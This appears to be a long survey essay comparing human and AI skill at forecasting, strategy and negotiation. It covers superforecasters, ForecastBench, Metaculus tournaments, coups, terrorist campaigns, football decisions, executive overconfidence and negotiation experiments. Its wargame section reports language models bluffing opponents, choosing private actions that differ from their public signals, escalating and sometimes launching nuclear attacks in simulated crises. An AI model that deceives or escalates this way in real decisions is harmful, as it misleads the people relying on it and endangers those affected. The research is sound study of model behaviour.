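Tetlock's later work is the best evidence that some people can predict politics. A US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about events more than a month but less than a year away. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability estimate lay between 10% and 90%, so nobody could do well on easy cases alone. One question, cited in *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, was whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014.

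The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Its most accurate members became known as superforecasters. With so many people taking part, some would have come out on top by luck, but they would have been unlikely to stay there. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports that forecasting skill was "surprisingly consistent over time", based on more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. People did better if they scored well on cognitive tests, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. Training in probability helped, and so did working in a team that shared information and argued about reasons.

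More recent data gives an idea of how large the advantage is. ForecastBench, a continuing test of human and AI forecasters, converts Brier scores to a scale on which constant 50% answers earn 50 and perfect foresight earns 100:

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100\,\bigl(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\bigr).$$

Harford gives 68.9 for superforecasters and 62.8 for ordinary people. These figures correspond to Brier scores of about 0.10 and 0.14, so the superforecasters' squared error was roughly 30% lower. That lead is substantial, but 68.9 is still much closer to 50 than to 100. Some events may be unpredictable, so even the best possible forecaster might not reach 100.

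Professional intelligence analysts also have a better record than Tetlock's first book suggests. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, which contradicts the finding that experience is worthless. The reports were Canadian and dated from March 2005 to December 2011, and the analysts were right about three-quarters of the time, according to *Forecasting can be useful, but only if done well* (2014), a blog post quoting *The Economist*.

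In *Judging political judgment*, a published reply, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) worried about "apple-orange comparisons" with the earlier research. An obvious concern is that the questions may have differed in difficulty, since Tetlock had set his experts' questions, whereas the analysts' forecasts came from their ordinary work. In Policy Options, Mandel gives the example of an analyst who thought it very unlikely, one chance in ten, that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Most pairs of countries make no such decision in most six-month periods. An analyst who made many forecasts like this, along with some about things that were almost sure to happen, would show excellent discrimination without much insight. Good calibration doesn't rule out this explanation, since it is also easier to achieve on easy questions.

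Still, the analysts' record is evidence about the advice governments receive. Much of that advice may be accurate because much of it concerns fairly predictable things. The result also fits Kahneman and Klein's view that analysts can become skilled at short-term judgments.

Superforecasters have conspicuously failed in one area, forecasting AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted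 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

The worst misses were in mathematics. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics) that year. Todd notes that in September OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. Specialists had done no better; in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for such a result was about 2054.

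These misses are correlated, because anyone who misjudged the overall pace of AI would get nearly all the questions wrong in the same direction. The record may therefore reflect one large mistake rather than dozens. Todd explains that his early forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it, but progress then stayed on the faster trend. He would have done better with Tetlock's rule that the recent past will continue. Still, the episode shows that subject knowledge can matter more than general forecasting skill, which Tetlock's first study gave little reason to expect.

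### AI against superforecasters

The questions in ForecastBench are about events that have not happened yet, so AI systems can't have read the answers during training. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs the benchmark. Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

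The institute's July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, discards what is outdated or irrelevant, and asks several language models for a forecast. Another model then examines their reasoning and gives a final probability.

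If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. The data therefore don't reveal a difference in accuracy, though this doesn't prove equality. The institute describes its results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. Harford's figures from October 2026 are 68.8 for the best specialised systems and 68.9 for superforecasters. Language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61, just behind the public.

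Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are worth considering.

The human forecasts date from July 2024, while the AI systems have been answering newer questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on a single day, and that only 57 of their market questions have been resolved.

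A more serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who repeated the price would have scored 70.93 on these questions in August 2026. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 when they saw the price, slightly worse than repeating it, and 51.5 when they didn't, barely better than always forecasting 50%.

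Cassi's system scored 5.67 points above the copying level, and the superforecasters scored 4.67 above it. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some cited them in their reasoning. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did clearly better after he corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. So on market questions, ForecastBench mostly measures how much a forecaster adds to what the crowd already knows, and the best humans and the best AI system both seem to add a little.

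Comparing published scores from different dates can also mislead. In the spring of 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* correctly reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August the superforecasters' score was 75.6, one point behind Cassi's, although none of their forecasts had changed. The pool of questions had become harder, which lowered everyone's score.

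Good Judgment puts more weight on a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on American interest-rate decisions. The AI did as well as the market but no better, and its written reasoning showed that it relied on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they correctly gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market's estimate was in the low 90s (percent). This single case is weak evidence, because a forecast of 92% would have scored almost as well, with a Brier score of 0.0064 compared with the superforecasters' 0.

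The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would settle some of this. Harford wrote in October that it was still gathering human forecasts. Alexander was still citing the July result on 19 November, and the institute does not appear to have published new figures by early December.

### AI against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts in its FutureEval competition. Ten professional forecasters and many AI bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then combines the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. It chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so they can't get onto the team through luck on the questions used to compare the teams.

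The score in the table below is the bot team's average lead per question, so a negative number means the professionals were more accurate. It depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a team that gave the right answer 50% would trail by about 20 points if the other team gave it 61%, and by about 1.25 points if the other team gave it 50.6%.

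| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Through the middle of 2025 the bots showed no sign of catching up, and Metaculus found overwhelming evidence that the professionals were better. Then nearly the whole gap disappeared between one tournament and the next. In Metaculus's detailed analysis of the spring 2026 season, the two teams had 99 questions in common, and the result was compatible with anything from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap of 0.26 points was far too small to distinguish from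 zero.

In July, Good Judgment cited FutureEval as evidence that professionals still led AI by a large margin. That was true of the 2025 results, but it no longer holds after the 2026 seasons.

Humans do better when forecasters are compared individually. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and in the summer four of the ten did. A person who wants one good forecaster may therefore do best with a top human, but a team of ten bots is cheaper than a team of ten professionals. Larger bot teams are not always better. In the summer season, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points because the weaker bots lowered its score.

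Open competitions give similar evidence. In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on about 50 questions a season, such as who will win an election in Nepal. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) reports that humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by late August, AI held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions. He now thinks he overrated the role of judgment. Humans often rely on it because they lack time for analysis, while an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system worked through Ethiopian election results published in Amharic.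 De Neufville doesn't read much into cup standings, though, because luck matters a great deal over 50 questions.

ForecastBench and FutureEval make it likely that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on these kinds of questions. FutureEval is the stronger evidence because it compared AI with current human forecasters on the same questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting has held so far. But the relative reading of the bound, on which AI does worse than people, no longer fits the best systems on these questions. If those systems match superforecasters, they are probably also much better than the typical expert in Tetlock's first study, since the tournament results suggest that superforecasters outperform those experts.

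### What short questions leave untested

All the scored questions in FutureEval's spring season resolved between January and May 2026. Typical ones asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by mid-March. Someone had already decided that each question was worth asking and worded it to have a clear answer. A foreign minister has to notice which questions are worth asking, such as whether a quiet border now needs attention.

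A minister also needs to know what will happen *if* the government acts. Alexander distinguishes two kinds of forecast that ordinary questions leave out. One is the conditional forecast, which gives the chance of one event if another occurs, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. About a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts he consulted believed that AI was still behind top superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute is working on a better test.

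Even a good conditional forecast may not help with a decision. Suppose the Democrats tend to win when the economy is already bad. A Democratic victory then predicts a bad economy the following year, even if it does nothing to cause one. A government choosing a policy needs to know what causes what, but nobody can check this in the real world because each election happens only once. The institute plans to test causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. However, a war in *Freeciv* is much simpler than a real one.

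Nobody in these tournaments is trying to make the forecasters wrong, but an opponent can exploit a forecast that guides policy. If a government leaves a border unguarded because its forecasters put the chance of an attack at 3%, an enemy who finds out has a new reason to attack, so the 3% estimate is no longer accurate.

A defender of the bound could also point out that a question with a clear answer in three months is a verifiable task. Developers can score thousands of such forecasts automatically, so AI's success at them is roughly what we would expect if the bound held, even if AI remained poor at judging whether an alliance will keep a country safe for 20 years. That defence is fair, but it also weakens the case for human experts. Superforecasters earned their reputation on events less than a year away, and no comparable record shows that they, or anyone else, can make the 20-year judgment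 well.

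## How good are human strategists in war, politics and business?

A general's record depends partly on who commanded the other army, unlike a forecaster's score, which depends only on what happens. We can therefore learn little from results alone about whether generals are any good.

In a contest with one winner and one loser, half of the contestants lose however skilled they are. Chess ratings illustrate this. Leaving draws aside, they rest on a formula of roughly the following kind, in which A's chance of beating B depends only on the difference between their skills, $s_A$ and $s_B$:

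$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If every chess player improved by the same amount, their chances of beating one another would not change. Beginners playing one another lose as often as they win, and so do grandmasters. The fact that half of military commanders lose therefore does not show that they are incompetent.

Unlike chess, a war can leave both sides worse off than if they had settled beforehand. Even then, neither government was necessarily foolish, since a reasonable gamble can turn out badly.

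We get better evidence by comparing strategists' results with their own predictions, options and goals than with their opponents' results. If they were sure of success and often failed, they were overconfident. If they passed up a choice that anyone could have calculated to be better, they made an avoidable mistake. If they said what they wanted, we can check whether they got it. None of these tests is perfect, because a person can be realistic about the odds and still choose badly, better choices are easy to calculate only in simple settings, and people don't always say what they really want.

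### Coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempted coups in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. It merges 14 earlier lists, with doubtful cases checked against news reports. An attempt counts if the military or other members of the state apparatus illegally and openly try to remove the chief executive, and it succeeds if they hold power for at least seven days. By that rule, the 1991 Soviet coup failed, because the plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

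Insiders who openly move against a ruler have had about an even chance of success. Because every attempt has one winner and one loser, the combined win rate of plotters and rulers must be 50%, but plotters alone could have succeeded in 10% of attempts or 90%.

The success rate of coups tells us much less about plotters' skill, because plotters choose when to strike. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a research website, puts the updated total at 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years (one country for one year), or about 4%. It argues that no one would stage a coup without some assurance of success. Officers who see a 5% chance mostly don't try, so they don't appear in the data. To judge those who did act, we would need to know what odds they expected. They were badly overconfident if they thought they had a 90% chance, but right if they thought they had a 50% chance. Some may have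 known that their odds were poor and acted anyway because they expected to be arrested.

The count also leaves out conspiracies that the authorities broke up before anyone acted. Powell and Thyne had good reason to exclude these, because newspapers miss many plots and governments invent others to justify repression. They dropped 167 supposed attempts, mostly plots and rumours, because they involved no open challenge. Counting all 167 as genuine failures would lower the success rate to about 36%. The rate for everyone who began planning a coup is probably lower still.

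Seven days in power is also a modest achievement. Powell and Thyne considered a stricter test, whether the conspirators installed a government of their own choosing, but rejected it because it is almost impossible to verify what conspirators want. The officers who took over Mauritania in 2005 held elections and banned members of the military from running, and it's hard to say whether they had planned to. The data therefore measure how often people take power but don't show whether they use it well.

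But taking power matters most for the proposed bound. The dataset counts only coup attempts by people who already belonged to the state, many of whom commanded soldiers, and excludes rebels and foreign armies. These insiders succeeded about half the time, and an outsider with the same strategic ability would presumably do worse.

### Terrorist groups and their stated aims

Terrorist groups usually announce what they want, so their results can be compared with their aims. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms made this comparison for all 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He listed 42 policy aims, such as expelling an occupying army or setting up an Islamic state, and rated progress on each as a total, partial or limited success, or no success.

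The groups achieved three of the 42 aims, or 7%. Hezbollah achieved two of them by driving international peacekeepers out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and Israeli forces in 2000. The third was a partial success by the Tamil Tigers, who controlled parts of the Sri Lankan coast from 1990. If the four limited successes also count, the rate rises to 17%.

Abrahms deliberately made some of his rules generous. He credited terrorism with every success, even where something else, such as a peace process, might have helped. He also did not mark campaigns down for backfiring, as when Israel reoccupied large parts of the West Bank in 2002 in response to attacks.

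A low success rate could mean that the groups were weak and wanted a lot. All 22 attempts to transform or destroy a country failed, while five of the eight attempts to gain territory or expel foreign troops failed. Even a brilliant strategist with a few hundred followers would fail to turn Greece communist. To fault the strategy, we need to know whether the same groups could have done better with a different one.

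Abrahms thinks terrorist groups could have achieved more of their aims by not attacking civilians. In his data, groups that mainly attacked military and diplomatic targets achieved three of their 14 aims, while those that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of their 28. He argues that when people see their fellow citizens killed, they conclude that the attackers want to destroy their society, and so refuse concessions even if the demand is limited. If he is right, these groups misjudge how their opponents will react, which the experts tested by Green and Armstrong also found hard to predict. But the pattern is based on only three successes, two of them by Hezbollah.

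The dispute over Abrahms's coding is largely about what counts as success. Robert Pape, another political scientist, reported that six of the 11 suicide terrorism campaigns he studied were associated with significant policy changes by the target state. Abrahms objects that Pape counted small concessions as victories. For example, Pape counted Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two successes, though the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167% during the period. Both success rates can be accurate, because Pape was asking whether a campaign gained anything and Abrahms was asking whether it achieved its main purpose.

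Rose, Murphy and Abrahms (2007) debated a harder case, the Madrid train bombings of 2004, in *Does Terrorism Ever Work?*. Days after the attack, Spanish voters elected a government that withdrew the country's troops from Iraq. Abrahms's list of aims includes none about Spain. He scored the nearest one, al-Qaida's wish to spare Muslims from "Crusader wars", as no success, so a method that tracks only a group's broadest aims can miss a real concession.

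His sample is also weak because all 28 groups were still active after 2001, so it could not include a group that had won and disbanded before then. Abrahms chose an official list to avoid picking famous victories, but the list may have excluded some victories. Abrahms (2013) replies that studies of other samples, by the RAND Corporation and Audrey Cronin, suggest that his original estimate was, if anything, too high.

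That defence was a response to *The Political Effectiveness of Non-State Violence* (Krause 2013), which argues that armed groups want political change but also want more members and money for themselves. An attack that makes a peace deal impossible may help a group outdo a rival, even if it is a poor way to win a state. Abrahms agrees that terrorists often care about things other than policy, but he doubts that attacking civilians helps with recruitment either, since groups that do it have fewer members than groups that don't.

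Abrahms also cites several studies that control for a group's size, age and foreign support, and still find that terrorism lowers the odds of winning concessions. Consistent with this, research on voters finds that attacks tend to increase support for parties that oppose compromise. This is better evidence of a strategic mistake than the 7% figure because it compares terrorism with other methods. However, Abrahms is summarising a debate in which he is a participant. The evidence also concerns only political aims, and a group that achieves none of them can still kill thousands of people.

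### Known better choices in American football

Nobody can calculate what the best choice would have been for most decisions in war, but it is possible for at least one common decision in American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it is still short after three, it usually kicks, either to score three points or to make the other team start farther back. It can instead use the fourth attempt to try for the remaining yards, but if that fails, the other team gets the ball where the play ended.

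The economist David Romer analysed this choice in *Do Firms Maximize?*, published in 2006. Using play-by-play records from three seasons of the National Football League, he estimated how many points each position on the field was worth to the team with the ball, including the value of what was likely to follow. If $p$ is the chance that the fourth attempt succeeds and $V$ is the value of the resulting position, the team should go for it when

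$$p\,V_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,V_{\text{failure}} > V_{\text{kick}}.$$

Suppose a team is two yards from the goal line. A kick is almost certain to earn three points. A touchdown is worth about seven, and the team has roughly a three-in-seven chance of scoring one, so an attempt also earns three points on average. But if the attempt fails, the opponents have to start from their own two-yard line, a much worse position than they would have after a successful kick. So going for the touchdown is better, although most coaches would have kicked.

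Romer studied first-quarter decisions because a team that early in the game should try to gain as many points as it can. He calculated that teams should have gone for it on 1,068 fourth downs, but they kicked on 959 of them, or 90%. On the 1,604 where he calculated that they should kick, they almost always did. Nearly all the mistakes were therefore overly cautious decisions.

These were highly paid professionals making a familiar decision, with good records available and millions of people watching. Yet when the bold choice was right, they got it wrong nine times out of ten. But Romer estimated that better choices would win a team only about one more game every three seasons. Kovash and Levitt's estimates for pitching and passing, described earlier, were also modest, and large mistakes in professional sport may be corrected quickly.

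It is also possible that the coaches knew what they were doing. Fans blame a coach more when a bold decision fails than when a cautious one slowly loses the game, so a coach who wants to keep his job may be right to kick. As with Krause's point about armed groups, a choice that is bad for the stated goal can be good for the person making it. Politicians face similar incentives, so it is hard to tell whether they lack skill or have a different aim.

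### Overconfidence among finance chiefs

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey measured overconfidence in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013). For ten years they asked the chief financial officers of American companies to predict the stock market's return over the next year. Each executive also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen between the two figures about 80% of the time, but across more than 13,300 responses it did so 36% of the time.

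If returns follow a bell curve and the executives' central guesses were right, their ranges were only a little over a third as wide as they should have been, because a range that covers 80% of a bell curve extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side and one that covers 36% extends about 0.47. The sample is smaller than it looks, since everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return. Ten years of quarterly surveys contain only about 40 separate outcomes, including the crash of 2008. Still, the gap between 80% and 36% is very large.

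Predicting the stock market isn't a finance chief's job, and Kahneman and Klein would expect nobody to be good at it, but the executives could have allowed for the uncertainty by giving wide ranges. Those who were too sure about the market were also too sure about their own companies' prospects, and their companies tended to invest and borrow more. This fits the idea that people who underestimate uncertainty take bigger risks, though it doesn't prove that overconfidence caused the borrowing.

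These studies support the claim that experienced strategists make avoidable mistakes, though they don't show that strategists are incompetent in general. The best measurements come from football and finance, where researchers can calculate the right answer or learn it a year later. The evidence on coups and terrorism is more relevant to catastrophic risk, but it is a weaker measure of skill.

### Wargames that compare people with language models

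Governments have long used wargames, in which people play the leaders in an imagined conflict, to train officials and try out plans. Researchers now give the same scenarios to language models. Most of these studies measure how closely the models' choices resemble people's, not whether the choices are good. A chess program that always made the same move as an average club player would play no better than that player, and a much better program would make the same moves less often.

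*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on many choices. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), however, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and unable to represent meaningful differences between opponents. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The study also didn't establish who chose better, because nobody knows how the crisis would have ended.

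A newer study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compared six models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, with groups of students on American MBA programmes. Each group played a country or organisation in one of four simulations, which covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models received the same background material and menus.

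In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude matching the students most often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, which is about the same as the 17% to 33% expected from picking at random among three to six options.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people adapt differently as a crisis develops, but a simpler explanation may be that they had different information. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. The published prompt calls for both rounds in a single answer, so the model apparently had to make its second set of choices without knowing the results of the first. People who chose without those results would probably have diverged from the students too.

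The prompt also has each model decide for all the countries at once, so the model never faced an opponent trying to outwit it, and the experiment can't show how it would cope with one. Solopova and colleagues state that agreement with the students doesn't measure strategic quality. The students weren't experienced diplomats, so even perfect agreement would not have shown expert ability.

Payne's own experiment included opponents, but they were other models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Its options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a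 more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told it was an accident.

The models often bluffed, and they reasoned at length about what the other side believed. Their threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. No model gave way or withdrew, even when it was losing, though some reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

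In games between different models, Claude won 67%, GPT-5.2 won 50% and Gemini won 33%. Every game has one winner and one loser, so these figures must average 50%. They rank the three models against one another but don't show whether any of them is a good strategist. Payne had no human players for comparison, and he judges the models' behaviour mainly against theories of how leaders act in a crisis. Win rates also leave out both sides' interest in avoiding nuclear war, which is probably the most important thing for a real leader to get right.

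The ranking also depended on whether the games had a deadline. Without one, Claude won every game and GPT-5.2 won none. With one, Claude's win rate fell to 33% and GPT-5.2's rose to 75%. Lamparth and colleagues also found that the framing of a scenario made a large difference. While Payne's models kept escalating, the models in the simulations by Solopova and colleagues mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation. So a model's conduct in one wargame may be a poor guide to its conduct in another, let alone in a real crisis.

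A more informative test would put people and models in the same position against the same opponents many times and score the results. For wars and crises, it would still measure only success in a simulation. The simulation's rules determine which moves work, and its designers may have got those rules wrong.

### The debate about business strategy

Business looks easier to study, because there are many companies and their profits are public. At a University of Utah conference in August 2025, scholars debated whether AI can do strategy, and the journal *Strategy Science* published their essays the following March. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), the disagreement is partly about facts about AI and partly about what to compare it with.

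Felipe Csaszar answers yes, provided that researchers make strategy easier to verify. He accepts that AI now has no clear signal from which to learn strategy, which is the proposed bound's central obstacle. He proposes building tests. In some, an AI would predict how share prices will react to a company's announcement or whether a new product will sell. In others, experts would compare its plans with plans written by people.

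Csaszar imagines a system of several AI agents, with one proposing a plan, another criticizing it and others playing the competitors and customers. Such a system could examine millions of options. He points out that programs for chess and Go became superhuman by combining a fairly rough judgment of each position with an enormous search.

But a large search can also magnify the errors in that rough judgment. Suppose a million business plans are all worthless, and the AI's estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of $1 million. The plan that looks best will appear to be worth nearly $5 million. A chess program can test its top-rated move by playing the game out many times, and discard it if it does badly. A company usually gets one attempt, so judging plans accurately matters more than generating many of them.

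Teppo Felin argues that AI is poorly suited to strategy because it learns from the past and from averages, while strategy depends on seeing value where others don't. He asks readers to imagine a language model trained on everything written up to 1633. Its answer to a question about Galileo would be that the Earth doesn't move, because almost all its training texts said so. Felin adds that researchers in Zurich have trained models only on texts from before a certain date, such as 1913, and that these models reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time.

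This argument is too strong, because if language models could never go beyond what their training texts say, they couldn't have produced new mathematics, such as the solution to a Millennium Problem that, as Todd notes, OpenAI published in September 2026. Felin could answer that a proof can be checked and a business strategy can't. That position is easier to defend, but it restates the proposed bound, since it relies on the lack of feedback rather than on a general inability to create anything new.

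Felin's better evidence is Bonelli's study of venture capitalists. Investors who adopted machine learning and other data tools became better at picking companies that resembled past successes. They also became less likely to back the unusual companies that turned into rare, enormous successes, which a venture fund's profits often depend on. Unlike most research in the debate, this study used real investments and their results. But it covers people using predictive tools, not a modern language model choosing investments on its own.

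Karim Lakhani answers the complaint that AI doesn't understand causes by arguing that executives rarely reason that carefully either. He says they make rough judgments from incomplete information, so AI should be compared with a human expert rather than a perfect reasoner. As an example, he cites a German study in which experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities and had a false-positive rate of about 31%.

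Lakhani is right about the comparison, but dentists are a poor stand-in for chief executives. Researchers could calculate the dentists' error rates only because they could determine which teeth had cavities. No one has a similar way to determine which corporate strategies are correct, so the dentists' error rates show that experts can be surprisingly bad, but not how bad strategists are.

He also describes an experiment with the Boston Consulting Group. Consultants who used GPT-4, a model from 2023, did 40% better on tasks within its abilities and 20% worse on tasks beyond them. The danger is that people may not know in advance which kind of task they have. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist on the panel, adds that it isn't clear what would count as a correct answer in training examples for major strategic decisions.

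Several of the studies cited in AI's favour rely on opinion. In one by Csaszar and colleagues, experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme. In another, by Boussioux and colleagues, evaluators judged that people working with AI produced more valuable ideas than a human crowd. Hullman cites the same study as evidence that the AI's ideas were less novel. Ratings like these show that AI can write a plan that impresses professionals, but they don't show whether the plan would work. The ability still matters in practice, because investors use such impressions to decide where to put their money.

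James Evans, a sociologist, warns that impressive advice can make people's judgment worse. In his group's experiments, people who received one confident recommendation from an AI felt sure of themselves but were poor at telling true information from false. People did better when they heard two AIs argue opposing sides. Executives who are already too sure of their forecasts may not benefit from a fluent adviser that agrees with them.

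Even an AI that had learned to forecast accurately could be a bad strategist. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, in the same journal, presents a mathematical model of a market in which every firm lets an AI choose its business model. Each AI sees the results of the options it tries but not of those it rejects. Suppose one business model would earn 10 and another 15, but the AI estimates that the second would earn only 8. It chooses the first, correctly predicts earnings of 10, and never sees evidence that the second would have earned more. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, meaning that the firm's choice is best given its estimates and nothing it observes contradicts them.

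In the model, the AIs come to predict their own results almost perfectly while better strategies remain untried. People have the same problem, like the recruiter who never sees how rejected candidates would have performed. The model assumes that humans can notice options missing from the AI's list, so it isn't evidence that they are better at finding them. It does show why good calibration, which finance chiefs lack, isn't enough to make someone a good strategist.

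None of the studies of business plans or consultants let an AI run a company's strategy and then measured how the company performed. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* reports no known case of a firm using an AI system as its strategist from start to finish. Lakhani proposes tournaments in which people, people with AI and eventually AI agents alone would work on the same strategic problems and be scored objectively. Until such tournaments are held, the comparison between AI and humans is much less certain for strategy than for forecasting, where both have answered the same questions and their answers have been checked against what happened.

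## How well do people negotiate, and how do AI negotiators compare?

Negotiation is easier to test than strategy because researchers can give each side a sheet showing how many points each term is worth, let them bargain, and add up what the deal is worth to both. A few studies have also had people negotiate against AI.

### Dividing value and creating it

When two people haggle over the price of a used chair, every dollar one of them gains is a dollar the other loses. When they have several issues to settle, they can also increase the deal's total value by each giving way on what they care about less.

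*Effects of Experience and Advice on Process and Performance in Negotiations* (Steinel, Abele and De Dreu, 2007) used an exercise in which a union and an employer bargain over four issues. Each side sees only its own points. On two of the issues, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the total value of the deal depends only on the other two, salary and medical coverage.

| Outcome | Union | Employer |
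|---|---|---|
| Highest salary | 4,000 | 0 |
| Lowest salary | 0 | 1,600 |
| Most medical coverage | 1,600 | 0 |
| Least medical coverage | 0 | 4,000 |

Outcomes in between are worth proportionate amounts. If the two sides meet halfway on both issues, each gets 2,800 points. If the union instead gets the highest salary and accepts the least coverage, each side gets 4,000, even though each has lost one issue completely. The extra 1,200 points for each side are the joint gain, the value both sides can obtain by trading away what they care about less.

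Let $s$ and $m$ be how far salary and medical coverage go the union's way, from 0 to 1. The total value of the deal is then

$$\underbrace{4000s + 1600m}_{\text{union}} + \underbrace{1600(1-s) + 4000(1-m)}_{\text{employer}} = 5600 + 2400\,(s-m).$$

Any deal that treats the two issues alike is worth 5,600 points in total, whether the sides split both issues evenly or one side wins both. The total rises to a maximum of 8,000 if each side wins the issue it values more, and falls to 3,200 if each wins the issue it values less.

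### What people miss

Thompson and Hastie report in *Social perception in negotiation* that most negotiators expect the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Someone who believes this has no reason to look for a trade. De Dreu (2014) explains in *Negotiating Deals* that when people don't know what the other side wants, they assume it wants the same things they do, and just as much.

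People can even fail to notice when they want the same thing. Suppose the union and the employer would both like a new contract to start in January, but each thinks the other wants July, so they compromise on April. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, call this the lose-lose effect and found it to be pervasive in a review of 32 experiments. Some people settled for the worse outcome even though they realised their interests were compatible.

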